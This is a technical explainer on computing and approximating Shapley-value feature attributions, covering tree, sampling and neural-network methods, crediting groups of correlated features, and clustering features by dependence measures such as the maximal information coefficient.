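The lender's model $10 + 20x_1 + 10x_2 + 40x_1x_2$ is equivalent to a tree with four leaves. For an applicant with both marks and a background row with neither, the calculation is:

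| Leaf | Output | Missed payment | High debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks | 80 | +40 | +40 |
| Missed payment only | 30 | +15 | −15 |
| High debts only | 20 | −10 | +10 |
| Neither | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **30** |

With the other three possible background rows, the attributions are (0, 50), (60, 0) and (0, 0). If all four rows are equally common, the averages are 25 and 20, the same values the Shapley formula gives.

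The running time is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the number of background rows. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and 100 background rows, that is 6.4 million steps per prediction, regardless of how many features the data have.

### The version that imitates conditioning

An older, "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP uses no background rows. Where a test involves an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows that reached the test. Its inventors intended this as an estimate of the conditional value function. But the weights reflect only the tests higher up in the tree, so the algorithm ignores any information that a known feature tested further down gives about an absent one tested above it.

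Filom and colleagues showed in 2023 that the result can depend on how the tree is written. In their example, slightly simplified here, two features are each either low or high:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 33% of rows, output 2.03 | 27% of rows, output 1 |
| $x_1$ high | 1% of rows, output 2.03 | 39% of rows, output 2 |

A tree can test either feature first and still give exactly these outputs. Take a case with $x_1$ low and $x_2$ high, whose output of 1 is 0.74 below the average. The attributions are:

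| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |

Suppose the tree tests $x_2$ first. When only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm uses the shares of low and high $x_1$ among rows with high $x_2$, the correct conditional calculation. When only $x_1$ is known, it uses the overall shares of $x_2$, the marginal calculation. Testing $x_1$ first reverses this, along with the ranking of the two attributions. The two trees are almost equally good by the criteria that training programs use to choose tests, so training could produce either one.

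More data would not remove the discrepancy. The same shortcut for trees did no better than the marginal method in Aas and colleagues' ten-feature test.

### What exact calculation costs

Computer scientists consider a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems called #P-hard involve counting solutions and are thought to be even harder.

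In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that with independent features, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For yes/no features, they change the features' probabilities several times, compute the average output each time, and solve a system of equations for the total value of all coalitions of each size. With 20 features, each attribution then requires 40 such averages instead of a million coalitions.

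This helps only if the averages are easy to compute. They are easy for linear models and decision trees, but #P-hard for a neural network with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions. They are also #P-hard for logistic regression when the output is a probability, though its log odds are linear and therefore easy to explain.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved that exact conditional values are #P-hard when a dataset itself serves as the distribution. It follows that no repair of path-dependent TreeSHAP could make it exact in polynomial time, unless the widely held belief about hard problems is wrong. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the results to more value functions:

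| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for independent features, otherwise NP-hard or harder |
| Trees that vote on a class | NP-hard or harder | NP-hard or harder |
| Neural networks | NP-hard or harder | NP-hard or harder |

For neural networks, the problem remains hard even if a single reference input supplies all the absent values. For tree ensembles, the difficulty depends on which output the analyst explains. Explaining a boosted classifier's score is tractable because the score is a sum over trees, but explaining the class chosen by a majority vote is intractable.

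These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on marginal attributions. Its algorithm starts with all coalitions in one group and calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every member. It then repeatedly splits groups by whether a certain feature is present, which narrows the ranges. It can stop splitting a group once the two ends of that group's range meet.

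With 100 background rows, listing every coalition ran out of graphics card memory with more than 20 features. The new algorithm gave exact values for up to 25 features, taking about five minutes on the largest dataset. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every attribution to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach 1% in ten minutes. It also failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. An image network with 64 patches took 34 seconds to explain exactly, because its output was the same for many coalitions.

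### Sampling coalitions

Most analysts accept an estimate instead. Permutation sampling reveals the features in random orders and averages each feature's contributions. If a feature's contributions have standard deviation $\sigma$ across orders, the standard error after $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt m$. In the lender example with independent features, the missed payment contributes 20 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so $\sigma$ is 5. A hundred orders give a standard error of 0.5 points, and reducing the error to 0.05 points takes 10,000 orders.

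KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for attributions that add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ and minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of features and the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones. With every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same regression on a sample, and each evaluation of $v$ helps to estimate all the attributions at once. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee gave a variant with standard errors, which shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Their program stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the spread of the attributions.

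Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs makes the estimates much more accurate. If a program evaluates features 1 and 2 out of six, for example, it also evaluates features 3 to 6. The reason lies in the Shapley formula, where $v(S)$ and the value of the complementary coalition have equal weights and opposite signs. Only their difference matters:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr].$$

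*PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with pairing gives the same estimates as a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Interactions between two features therefore cause no sampling error, provided the sample is large enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

The error also depends on which coalitions are sampled. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large ones more often. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, introduced Leverage SHAP, which picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. They proved that the regression's error is nearly as small as possible when the number of evaluations is roughly proportional to $n \log n$. Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the standard KernelSHAP program. Researchers have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

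### Using the fact that few interactions matter

Any value function on $n$ features is a sum of $2^n$ terms, one for each set of features $T$. Each term is a coefficient times $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of the features in $T$. If only a few coefficients are large, an algorithm can find them from far fewer than $2^n$ evaluations of the value function. SPEX, ProxySPEX and FourierSHAP rely on this sparsity. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to a sample of coalitions and extracts the main interactions from the trees.

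An approximation of this kind can remain wrong however many coalitions the analyst samples, because the true value function may not be sparse. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits boosted trees and then estimates the remaining error by sampling. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates only the terms that affect Shapley values. These are the terms for which $T$ has an odd number of members, because switching to the complementary coalition reverses their sign and leaves the other terms unchanged. The paper's method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to choose promising odd terms and then estimates their coefficients by regression.

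They compared the methods with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors on their datasets with 30, 79 and 101 features. The outputs have different scales, so you can compare errors only within a column.

| Method | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
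| FourierSHAP | 0.077 | 0.17 | 190 |
| Boosted trees without correction | 0.00042 | 0.00070 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

On the largest dataset, the two approximations that rely entirely on a simplified value function did worse than plain permutation sampling. OddSHAP's squared error there was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's, so its typical error was between a fifth and a quarter as large.

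Such rankings may not carry over to neural networks. Boetius and colleagues note that researchers usually test estimators on very small networks or on models such as trees, whose exact values are available. When they tested estimators against their own exact values for larger networks, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree-based form of RegressionMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others.

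### Working through the network's layers

Some methods use the network's internal structure instead of sampling coalitions. Integrated Gradients follows a single path from the reference to the input, so the number of gradients it computes doesn't have to grow with the number of features. DeepSHAP works backwards from the output. At each layer, it takes the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference, and divides that difference among the layer's inputs. It then averages the results over many references to approximate the marginal attributions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends DeepSHAP to chains of different models.

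The approximation can be wrong even for a single unit. For example, when $f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (2, 1), the sum inside the brackets rises by 3 and the output rises by 2. The layer-wise rule therefore multiplies each feature's change by ⅔, which gives 1.33 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

The 2021 tests measured how hiding features in order of their attributions changed the model's output or loss, not how large this error was. On that measure, DeepSHAP did about as well as methods that treat the model as a black box, and it was about ten times faster. In tests on a colour-image network with 3,072 inputs, dark pixels received almost no credit when the only reference was a black image. Using a thousand randomly chosen training images as references corrected this.

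Choosing references similar to the person being explained can also reduce the number of impossible combinations. In a model of mortality, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population gave large attributions to his age and sex. Comparing him with other older men removed the effect of sex and increased the attribution to his physical activity. The values substituted for absent features then came from people more like him, but the method still ignored any dependence between features within that group.

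An analyst with many predictions to explain can train a second network that outputs attributions directly. FastSHAP, from 2022, trains such a network on a version of KernelSHAP's regression problem, using many cases and coalitions. Each new explanation takes one run of the network. Musco and Witter note that such methods reuse information from one case to explain another, while KernelSHAP computes each explanation from scratch. But if the trained explainer is wrong about an unusual case, rerunning it gives the same answer, whereas KernelSHAP can improve its estimate by sampling more coalitions.

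### What more computation can't fix

All these shortcuts deal with the number of coalitions. Take the model $f = x_1$ again, with a correlation of 0.9 and both features equal to 1. The marginal attribution to $x_1$ is 1 and the conditional one is 0.55. With $m$ background rows, permutation sampling estimates the attribution as 1 minus the average of $x_1$ in those rows, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$. The typical (root mean square) errors are:

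| Background rows | Distance from the marginal value | Distance from the conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

The estimate converges quickly, but it does not measure how much information $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known.

The same algorithm would converge to 0.55 if the analyst supplied the correct conditional value function, but any error in that function would carry over to the result. Standard errors don't reveal this kind of error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) gives standard errors that fall to zero once the sample includes every coalition, whether or not $v$ is estimated correctly.

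### Training a model on incomplete inputs

A model that accepts incomplete inputs needs no filler values for absent features. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, SHAPformer, which forecasts electricity demand. SHAPformer is a transformer, a type of neural network that combines pieces of its input using numerical weights. It sets the weights of absent features to zero. During training, each group of features is hidden with a probability of 50%.

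This can work even when the distribution is unknown because minimising the squared error trains a model to predict the conditional expectation, as in the regression methods for estimating $v(S)$. If the outcome in the example above is $x_1$ itself, the model would learn to output 0.9 when it receives only $x_2 = 1$. The method doesn't assume any form for the dependence, but the model has to learn the right output for every coalition.

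SHAPformer reduces the number of coalitions by grouping features. On data from a German grid operator, it forecast a week of hourly demand from 2,184 input values in 13 groups, one for each past day's demand and one for each other variable, such as temperature. Hertel and colleagues ran the model on all 8,192 coalitions of these groups, which took 0.6 seconds per explanation. Permutation sampling with an ordinary transformer and ungrouped features took 484 seconds. SHAPformer took 13 times as long to train as the ordinary transformer, and its forecasts were about 1% less accurate.

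Only the sum over coalitions is exact in these Shapley values, although Hertel and colleagues call the values themselves exact. They tested SHAPformer on artificial data with 14 groups, for which they could compute the correct attributions. SHAPformer's results were mostly close to these but gave too little importance to the month. The test favoured SHAPformer over methods that ignore dependence between features, because the correct attributions took account of that dependence.

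The SHAPformer paper also argues that the method's explanations are true to both the model and the data. The explanations use the model's own outputs for incomplete inputs, but nothing guarantees that these equal the average of its outputs for the matching complete inputs. The method also can't explain a model already trained in the usual way. On the grid data, SHAPformer's most important feature was past demand, while the ordinary transformer's explanations emphasised the hour and the day of the week. Both the models and the value functions differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the disagreement.

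Each additional group doubles the number of combinations. At the speed measured on the grid data, 30 groups would take about 22 hours per explanation. Hertel and colleagues suggest sampling the combinations in such cases. This brings back sampling error but still requires no filler values.

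## What changes when credit goes to groups of features?

Suppose a model makes predictions from seven sensors. Six of them measure the same signal and give nearly identical readings, and the seventh is independent of the rest. The model is

$$f = 0.5\,(x_1 + \dots + x_6) + x_7.$$

All seven readings average zero, and all equal 1 in the case to be explained. The shared signal adds 3 to the output and $x_7$ adds 1. Each of the six near-copies receives an attribution of only about 0.5, so $x_7$ ranks first among single features. If the six are counted as one feature, that feature ranks first.

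Under the conditional value function, this dilution of credit is unavoidable. Suppose $k$ features are exact copies with a joint effect of $E$, and the rest of the model is independent of them and simply adds to that effect. Whichever copy comes first in the order reveals the whole effect, and the other copies then add nothing. Each copy comes first among the $k$ equally often, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{E}{k}.$$

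The result is the same for the model $3x_1 + x_7$, which ignores five of the copies, because the coefficients don't matter here. A copy ranks below an independent feature with effect $e$ once $k$ exceeds $E/e$, which in the example means four or more copies. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved in 2021 that the shares of noisy copies also approach equality as the noise shrinks, if the model's slope is bounded.

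Under the marginal value function, dilution depends on how training distributes the coefficients among the copies. In the model $3x_1 + x_7$, $x_1$ gets the full 3. If training instead spreads that coefficient over the copies, the credit is spread over them too.

Miroshnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in the credit card data with six monthly bills. Their 2021 test used a CatBoost model with 20 features. The client's credit limit ranked above each individual bill but below the six bills as a group.

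However, a high score for a group doesn't prove that credit was diluted among its members. Six independent features that each contribute 0.5 also add up to 3. Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score high because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually.

### Dropping or transforming the copies

The simplest fix is to keep one copy, drop the others and retrain the model. If the copies are exact, the model loses no accuracy, and the remaining feature receives the full credit of 3.

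Near-copies are different, because each may contain a little information of its own. Let the signal $z$ be standard normal, let each of the six readings be $z$ plus independent noise with variance 0.1, and let the outcome be $3z$. Any two readings have a correlation of 0.91. The best prediction has a mean squared error of 0.82 from one reading and 0.15 from all six, because combining the readings cancels much of the noise. Dropping features also removes the differences between them. For example, keeping only one of a client's six monthly bills removes the information about whether the debt is growing.

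Another approach is to replace the features with their principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the features, ordered by how much of the variance they explain. For the six readings, the first component is proportional to their sum and explains 92% of the variance. A model trained on this component alone predicts as well as one trained on all six readings, and the component receives the full credit. But a component is harder to interpret than a sensor or a bill, especially if it mixes many different measurements. Dividing its credit among the original readings in proportion to their weights gives each reading 0.5.

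Principal component analysis also doesn't use the outcome. If two standardised, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the first component is proportional to their sum and carries 95% of the variance. If the outcome is their difference, a model that uses only this component can't predict it at all. Keeping every component avoids this loss, but uncorrelated components can still depend on each other, as $X$ and $X^2$ do in the example from the first section, so the marginal and conditional attributions can still differ.

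Both fixes are reasonable while someone is still building a model, but they don't explain a model already in use because they require a new one. Giving credit to groups of features changes the attribution without changing the model.

### Three ways to credit a group

Divide the features into $m$ groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, so that each feature belongs to exactly one. The most direct method calculates the ordinary Shapley values and adds them up within each group:

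$$\Phi_j^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in G_j} \phi_i.$$

The quotient game treats each group as a single player, whose features become known all at once. For a set of groups $A$, let $Q_A$ contain all the features in those groups. With $M$ for the set of all groups, the attribution to group $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(m-|A|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(Q_{A \cup \{j\}}) - v(Q_A)\bigr].$$

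Jullum and colleagues gave the name groupShapley to this calculation with the conditional value function.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives every feature its own attribution but takes the groups into account. For a feature $i$ in group $j$, which has $g$ members, it is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{A \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}}\ \sum_{T \subseteq G_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(m-|A|-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_A \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_A \cup T)\bigr].$$

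The Owen value is a feature's average contribution over the orders of adding features that keep each group together. Once one member of a group is added, the rest of the group must follow before any feature from outside it.

A game with three features shows how the three methods differ. The game is worth 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, and the groups are {1, 2} and {3}. In any order, the last feature to arrive receives the full credit of 1. Each feature is last in a third of all orders, so summing the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 gives their group ⅔. The quotient game has two players, each last in half the orders, so the same group receives ½. The Owen value excludes the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, where feature 3 interrupts the group. Feature 3 is last in two of the four remaining orders, and features 1 and 2 are last in one each, so feature 3 receives ½ and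 the other two receive ¼ each.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Group {1, 2} | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Quotient game | – | – | ½ | ½ |
| Owen value | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

The comparison extends to other models because every value function is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing games, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. If the team in one of these games has $t$ members across $q$ groups, with $t_j$ of them in group $j$, then summing the members' Shapley values gives that group $t_j/t$, while the quotient game gives it $1/q$. The two methods agree when the team has the same number of members in each of the $q$ groups, including when all its members are in one group.

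The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's attribution in the quotient game. However, features that play identical roles can receive different attributions if they are in different groups. Features 1 and 3 play identical roles in the game above, yet one receives ¼ and the other ½. If the groups were {1} and {2, 3}, their attributions would be reversed. Naudot and colleagues therefore advise grouping features only when they form a unit in meaning or in use.

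An analyst who already has the single-feature values can sum them for any grouping without recalculating them, whereas the quotient game requires a new calculation for every grouping. But summing doesn't undo the effect of duplicates under the conditional function. In the earlier example with $f = x_1$ and a correlation of 0.9, the unused $x_2$ received 0.45 as a single feature, but nine copies of it receive a total of 0.81. In the quotient game, the group of copies receives 0.45 however many there are, because one copy already contains all the information in the group. Two auditors who count the copies differently will therefore get the same score for the group, provided they agree on the groups.

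### The two-step Shapley value

The two-step Shapley value is a cheaper way to credit single features within groups. It first calculates each member's Shapley value in a game played by its own group alone. It then compares the group's attribution in the quotient game with what the group is worth by itself, and divides the difference equally among the members. With $v(\varnothing) = 0$, the formula is

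$$\phi_i^{(j)} + \frac{1}{g}\bigl[\Phi_j - v(G_j)\bigr],$$

where $\phi_i^{(j)}$ is the Shapley value in the group's own game.

In the three-feature game this gives ¼, ¼ and ½, the same as the Owen value. But the equal division can reward a feature that contributes nothing. Suppose the game is worth 1 whenever features 1 and 3 are present, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The Owen values are ½, 0 and ½. The two-step method instead gives features 1 and 2 ¼ each, because the group {1, 2} receives ½ in the quotient game and that credit is split equally.

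For the credit card result, Miroshnikov and colleagues used two-step values for the individual bills, so some of the even spread of credit among the bills may come from the method.

### When do sums and quotient games agree?

Jullum and colleagues proved in 2021 that summing and groupShapley give the same result under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{G_j})$, each of which uses the features of only one group.
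- The groups are independent of one another.

Each group then receives

$$f_j(x_{G_j}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_{G_j})\bigr].$$

Under these conditions, learning a feature changes the expected value of only its own group's function. The value function is therefore a sum of separate games, one per group. By efficiency, the credits of a group's members add up to the total value of that group's game, which is also the credit the group receives as a single player. The sensor example meets both conditions, so the six copies together receive 3 whether they are credited individually or as a group.

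The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jullum and colleagues tested what happens when they fail by simulating ten normally distributed features in three or five groups. For linear models without interactions, the two methods' results differed more as the correlation between all features increased. In another test, they kept the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The results remained similar when the groups were weakly correlated, which suggests that dependence between groups matters more than dependence within them.

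They reported a large gap for a non-linear model with interactions between groups, even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involved just two features from different groups. Both methods split the credit for such an interaction equally between the two groups, so the true gap is zero. The reported gap must have another cause, such as error from the random sampling they used to estimate the expectations.

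### Why the marginal and conditional answers coincide

Miroshnikov and colleagues proved in 2021 that if groups of features are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional value functions give the same quotient game, and therefore the same group attributions. This holds for any model, however strongly the features within a group depend on each other.

The reason is that a coalition in the quotient game contains only whole groups. If the features in $Q_A$ are known, all the absent features belong to other groups, and the known values say nothing about them. Drawing the absent features with or without regard to the known ones is then the same thing:

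$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_{Q_A} = x_{Q_A}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{Q_A}, X_{\bar Q_A})\bigr].$$

So an analyst can use the simpler marginal calculation without creating impossible rows or estimating a conditional distribution. The group attributions are also as stable as conditional ones, as they were in the earlier experiments with trained models.

Summing single-feature values within each group doesn't guarantee that the marginal and conditional totals agree. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the model $f = x_2x_3$ with the groups {1, 2} and {3}, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two features and all means are zero. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and we explain the prediction at the point where all three features equal 1. The marginal values sum to 0.5 for each group, while the conditional values sum to 0.35 for the first group and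 0.65 for the second. In the quotient game, both value functions give each group 0.5. The Owen and two-step values have the same group totals as the quotient game, so their marginal and conditional totals also agree.

Groups of features in real data are rarely independent. For the credit card data, Miroshnikov and colleagues trained a second model with a different boosting program and compared the two models' attributions under four groupings, from 15 groups down to 6. The models always differed less in their group attributions than in their single-feature attributions. With six groups, the total difference was about as large as the difference between the models' predictions, which is the upper limit for conditional attributions. With 12 groups, the researchers still regarded the marginal group attributions as only crude approximations of the conditional ones.

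### How much computation does grouping save?

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions. The quotient game, played on $m$ groups, has only $2^m$, which is smaller by a factor of $2^{n-m}$. For 50 features in five groups, that factor is about 35 trillion. In the credit card data, going from 20 features to 12 groups reduces the number of coalitions from 1,048,576 to 4,096. With the 500 background rows that Miroshnikov and colleagues used, explaining one prediction takes about 2 million model runs instead of 524 million.

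Attributing credit to single features within the groups takes more computation. For the six bills, the Owen value requires evaluating every combination of the 11 other groups with every subset of the bills, or $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ coalitions. The two-step value requires about $2^{12} + 2^6 = 4{,}160$.

Computing group attributions for tree models doesn't require listing coalitions. In 2022, Laberge and Pequignot adapted TreeSHAP to the marginal quotient game by counting groups instead of features along each path. If following a path requires three features from the case being explained, and two of them belong to one group, the path has two required players, and each receives half of the leaf's output. If one feature in a group must come from that case and another must not, the path contributes nothing, because a group's features are either all present or all absent.

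Their main application was a category encoded as several yes/no columns, such as marital status, which then receives a single attribution.

### What grouping leaves open

A group's attribution doesn't show which of its members matter. In 2021, Jullum and colleagues explained a car insurance model's predictions using three groups of features: personal information, track record and car. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim the most. They found this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group also included her income and education, among other features, so its score doesn't show whether the drive or the children were responsible. Members' effects can also cancel out. If one feature raises a prediction by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, the group may receive zero even though the model relies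 heavily on both.

The Owen value does divide the credit within a group. Naudot and colleagues recommend it for cases such as fraud detection. A mismatched location, a foreign IP address and VPN use all describe a suspicious login, but an investigator may still want to know which signal mattered.

But with marginal attributions, this division brings back the instability that grouping removed. In the earlier example of two nearly identical models, the group of $x_1$ and $x_2$ receives 2.1 in $f_0$ and 2.2 in $f_1$. Within the group, the Owen values are almost equal in $f_0$, but in $f_1$ all the credit goes to $x_1$, as with ordinary Shapley values. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that if the groups are independent, a feature that forms its own group does not have this problem.

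Conditional attributions within the group are more stable, and independence between groups makes them easier to estimate. The six bills would need 62 conditional distributions, none involving features outside the group. But the conditional function again splits the credit for near-copies almost equally. In the sensor example, each copy again gets about 0.5, so comparing single members with features outside the group produces the same misleading ranking.

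If the groups depend on each other, the dispute over how to handle absent features also applies to absent groups. In the example model $f = x_1$, the group of unused copies receives 0.45 under the conditional function but 0 under the marginal one. The marginal calculation can still create unrealistic rows, for example by combining one client's bills with another's much lower credit limit.

Merging dependent groups reduces these problems but makes the explanation less detailed. If every feature depends on some other, merging may continue until only one group is left. Its attribution is then the prediction minus the average prediction, which an analyst can calculate without any attribution method.

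## How can groups be found in tabular data when none are given?

If nobody can say in advance which columns of a table belong together, an analyst can group them by how strongly they depend on each other. The usual method is hierarchical clustering:

1. Measure the dependence between every pair of features. Twenty features make 190 pairs.
2. Turn each measurement into a distance, usually one minus the strength of the dependence. Duplicates are then at distance 0 and unrelated features at distance 1.
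3. Treat every feature as its own cluster. Merge the two closest clusters, and repeat until only one is left. The merges form a partition tree, in which the height of each merge is the distance between the two clusters.
4. Choose a cutoff and keep only the merges below it. The resulting clusters are the groups.
5. Compute an attribution for each group, for example with the quotient game.

The groups should be nearly independent of one another, because marginal and conditional group attributions then nearly agree. In 2019, Aas and colleagues clustered features to make Shapley values easier to read. They advised against letting the clusters differ from person to person, because that would make explanations for different people hard to compare.

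### Measures of dependence

The simplest measure of how closely two features are related is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which detects only linear relations. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it equals 1 whenever one feature always rises with the other, even along a curve. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the popular Python library scikit-learn, trains a random forest on breast-cancer data. The model reaches about 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any single feature makes so little difference that none seems important. The tutorial suggests clustering the features by Spearman's correlation and keeping one from each cluster. *ReSHAPe* (2026) similarly prunes 285 measurements from medical images, keeping the feature with the least skewed distribution in each group.

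Neither coefficient detects a symmetric U-shaped relation. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore used the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which Reshef and others introduced in 2011. It builds on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A variable that takes its values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ has entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ bits, and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair $(X,Y)$.

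To compute MIC, draw a grid over the scatter plot of the two variables and calculate the mutual information between a point's column and its row. Then divide by the largest value possible on a grid of that size. MIC is the highest result over all grids $G$:

$$\text{MIC} = \max_G \frac{I_G}{\log_2 \min(\text{rows},\ \text{columns})}.$$

When the score is computed from a sample, the grid needs a limit on its number of cells. Otherwise, a grid with two columns and a separate row for every data point would give a score of 1 even for unrelated variables. A common limit is the number of data points to the power 0.6, or about 63 cells for 1,000 points.

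Here are three invented pairs, with the values that unlimited data would give:

| Pair | Correlation | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Two evenly split yes/no features that match in 80% of rows | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $y = x^2$ | 0 | 0.92 |
| $x$ and $y$ are uniform from 0 to 1 and always in the same half of that range, but otherwise unrelated | 0.75 | 1 |

A cutoff chosen for one measure therefore doesn't suit another. At a cutoff of 0.7, the yes/no features form a group under correlation, where their distance is 0.4, but not under MIC, where it is 0.72. Two features can also have a MIC distance of zero without being duplicates. In the last pair, $x$ shows only which half $y$ is in, but a two-by-two grid already gives the maximum score.

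### A test with three known groups

In 2021, Miroshnikov and colleagues compared MIC with correlation on seven artificial variables. The first, $x_0$, is uniform between $-4\pi$ and $4\pi$. Three others are $x_0^2$, $\sin x_0$ and $0.5x_0$, each with some noise. The variable $x_4$ is independent of the rest, and $x_5$ and $x_6$ are the coordinates of points on a noisy circle. The correct groups are therefore $\{x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3\}$, $\{x_4\}$ and $\{x_5, x_6\}$.

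With a cutoff of 0.7, the MIC tree recovered all three groups. The correlation tree joined only $x_0$ and $x_3$, which are linearly related, and left the other five variables ungrouped.

The test uses relations that correlation can hardly detect. The true correlation is exactly zero for the parabola and the circle, and less than 0.2 in absolute value for the sine. The cutoff was also set with knowledge of the correct answer. The test shows that MIC can find groups linked by such relations, but not that real tables contain many of them.

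### The criticism of MIC

The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a relation that exists. Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, used 500 simulations to compare the power of three measures on eight kinds of relation. MIC had less power than distance correlation, another measure that detects non-linear relations, in every case except a high-frequency sine wave. It sometimes had less power than ordinary correlation too, including for straight lines. *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) introduced a variant with more power than MIC for many relations, though generally slightly less than distance correlation.

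The other dispute concerns equitability, the property that equally noisy relations get similar scores whatever their shape. This matters for clustering because a merge at a given height should mean the same thing anywhere in the tree. Miroshnikov and colleagues list equitability among MIC's advantages, but Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, defined it as the score depending only on $R^2$, the squared correlation between $y$ and its noiseless value, and proved that no useful measure can meet this definition exactly.

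Suppose $y = x + \text{noise}$. For any reversible function $h$, the same data also fit $y = h(x) + \text{noise}$ if the second noise term includes the difference between $x$ and $h(x)$. The definition allows this because the noise may depend on the noiseless value. The two descriptions have different values of $R^2$, but they must get the same score because the data are the same. A score that depends only on $R^2$ must therefore be constant.

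MIC's developers replied in 2015 with a weaker requirement, that a measure should reliably distinguish relations whose $R^2$ differs by enough. In *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power* (2015), the difference needed was 0.34 for a newer estimate called MICₑ, 0.96 for an estimate of mutual information, and 1, the full range, for distance correlation. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) attributes MIC's low power to default settings that favour equitability, and finds only small differences in power between the best methods. In gene data, one of these methods found 3,312 relations, and rank correlation found 74% of them. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015) uses TICₑ to test whether a relation exists and MICₑ to find the strongest relations.

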